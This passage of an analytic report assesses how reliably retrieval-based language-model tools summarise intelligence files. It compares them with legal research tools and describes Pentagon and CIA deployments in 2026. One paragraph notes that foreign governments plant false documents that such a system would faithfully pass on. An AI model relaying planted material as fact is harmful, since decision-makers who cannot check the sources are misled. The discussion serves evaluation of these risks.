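The smaller model stayed closer to the text but often failed to answer the question. Shorter passages helped a little, but the choice of model and the difficulty of the question mattered more. Both models struggled when the bill did not directly address the question.

Two of the answers Garrison and colleagues print raise doubts about the scoring. Asked which study of recruiting should have the highest priority for a research centre, GPT-4 replied that the passages did not rank the studies. This sensible abstention failed both tests. Asked what work in Taiwan "is being funded", both models listed activities such as reforming Taiwan's reserve forces, and these answers passed both tests. But Garrison and colleagues describe the activities as actions the Defense Department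 can take, and a draft authorisation bill does not establish that anyone is paying for them. An analyst who relied on these answers would report that possible activities were already being funded.

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force office asks, but does not answer, how anyone could verify that a language model meets Directive 203 when analysts use it for intelligence. The office notes that identical inputs can give different outputs, so a successful check on one summary would not guarantee that the next one complies. Neither the NSA's study nor the trial on the defence bill measured how often a system counts a repeated report twice or overlooks a withdrawal.

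### What carries over from legal research

Legal research tools are the closest measured comparison, and Magesh and colleagues found that they hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. Two of the causes also apply to intelligence tools, but the rates themselves do not, because intelligence tools use different models, documents and questions.

Retrieval can return outdated text. A withdrawn intelligence report, like an overruled case, can still match the question and contain no sign that it was withdrawn. Intelligence files may be more exposed to this problem than case law. Legal publishers use services such as KeyCite to flag bad law, while a withdrawal notice helps a search only if someone has linked it to the original report and to every report that repeats it.

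Legal tools also reported a party's argument as the court's finding, much as an intelligence summary can present a source's claim as fact. Retrieving more of a court opinion usually brings in the decision, but an intelligence report may contain a claim that nobody ever confirms or refutes. The summary should then attribute the claim to its source, however much of the report the model reads.

A legal rule is better established when ten courts follow it, because courts are bound by or defer to earlier decisions, but an intelligence analyst gains no further evidence from ten reports that repeat one source. A system that treats frequent repetition as a sign of reliability could therefore do well in law and badly in intelligence.

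Intelligence sources also differ from legal ones in their exposure to deception. Litigants may mislead a court, but a legal database does not normally contain false judgments planted by an opponent. Foreign governments try to plant false information, and ODNI lists possible denial and deception among the factors in a source's description. A RAG system that faithfully summarises a planted document passes the false information on to the reader, as the deceiver intended.

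Lawyers also have readers who can check their work. The Sixth Circuit judges opened the cases in Howe's brief, and an opposing lawyer has good reason to do the same. In *AI and expertise*, an article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as a task that decision-makers delegate because they cannot observe foreign deliberations or missile sites themselves. Many of them also cannot easily inspect the underlying reports, so an error the analyst misses is less likely to be noticed later.

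### Tools in use in 2026

The Pentagon has given most of its staff access to tools that answer questions about documents. Its GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Both new assistants are cleared to handle controlled unclassified information. The department describes its version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy, unclassified work such as planning, policy and logistics.

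More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published in September. Some of the work goes well beyond routine memos, such as the reports to Congress described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). By July, users had more than 100,000 custom AI agents on the platform, and the Pentagon's AI chief said it was looking at higher classification levels, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

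BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that some officials questioned the platform's results, despite the Pentagon's early claims for grounding in Google Search, and that some service members worried cached web material could contaminate those results. Web search also makes the problem of the three reports more common, because dozens of sites may carry the same news agency story.

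The CIA has used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that they are meant to help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people keep making the important decisions. The agency tested 300 AI projects in the previous year. Neither article explains which documents the automatic report used or how the agency checked it.

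None of these accounts of the Pentagon's and CIA's tools gives an error rate, though agencies may have measured one internally. Directive 505 requires intelligence agencies to audit their AI's performance periodically, but it only requires that agency staff be able to review the results. It also exempts AI that a department supplies to its intelligence agencies if they neither use it for intelligence nor host it on intelligence networks. This exemption may cover some office work on GenAI.mil. A single error rate for all of GenAI.mil would be of limited use because it would average the results of three companies' assistants and a huge number of custom agents.

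### The case for using these tools

The best argument for the tools is that nobody can read everything. Reading a file of 1,000 reports at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. An analyst could read 240 of them in an eight-hour day, and if they were chosen at random, the chance of including report 3 would be 24%. A search can cover all 1,000 in seconds. The Air Force office that asked how to verify compliance with Directive 203 also thinks the ability to summarise everything the agencies know about a topic is too powerful to ignore.

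CIA Director John Ratcliffe has argued that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that US intelligence could become obsolete unless it changes. Both arguments are about the risks of delay, and neither establishes how accurate the tools are. But people make serious errors too, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq showed, so a fair test would compare the tools with an analyst who has limited time.

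In a crisis, ODNI lets an agency issue a product before all its sourcing information is ready, as long as the agency reissues it with that information within 30 days. A fast overview from a RAG system could help in the first hours, but it would be riskier than a human draft with unfinished citations if the analyst did not yet know which reports the system had missed.

The benefit also depends on the task. When an analyst uses the tool to find reports and then reads them, a wrong summary wastes some time, but the analyst can correct it from the original. The tool can also do tedious work that people tend to skip, such as searching for the serial number of every cited report to see whether anyone has withdrawn it. But when the analyst asks how many sources confirm a move, the answer depends on where each report came from and on documents the search may not be able to reach, and faster retrieval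 provides neither.
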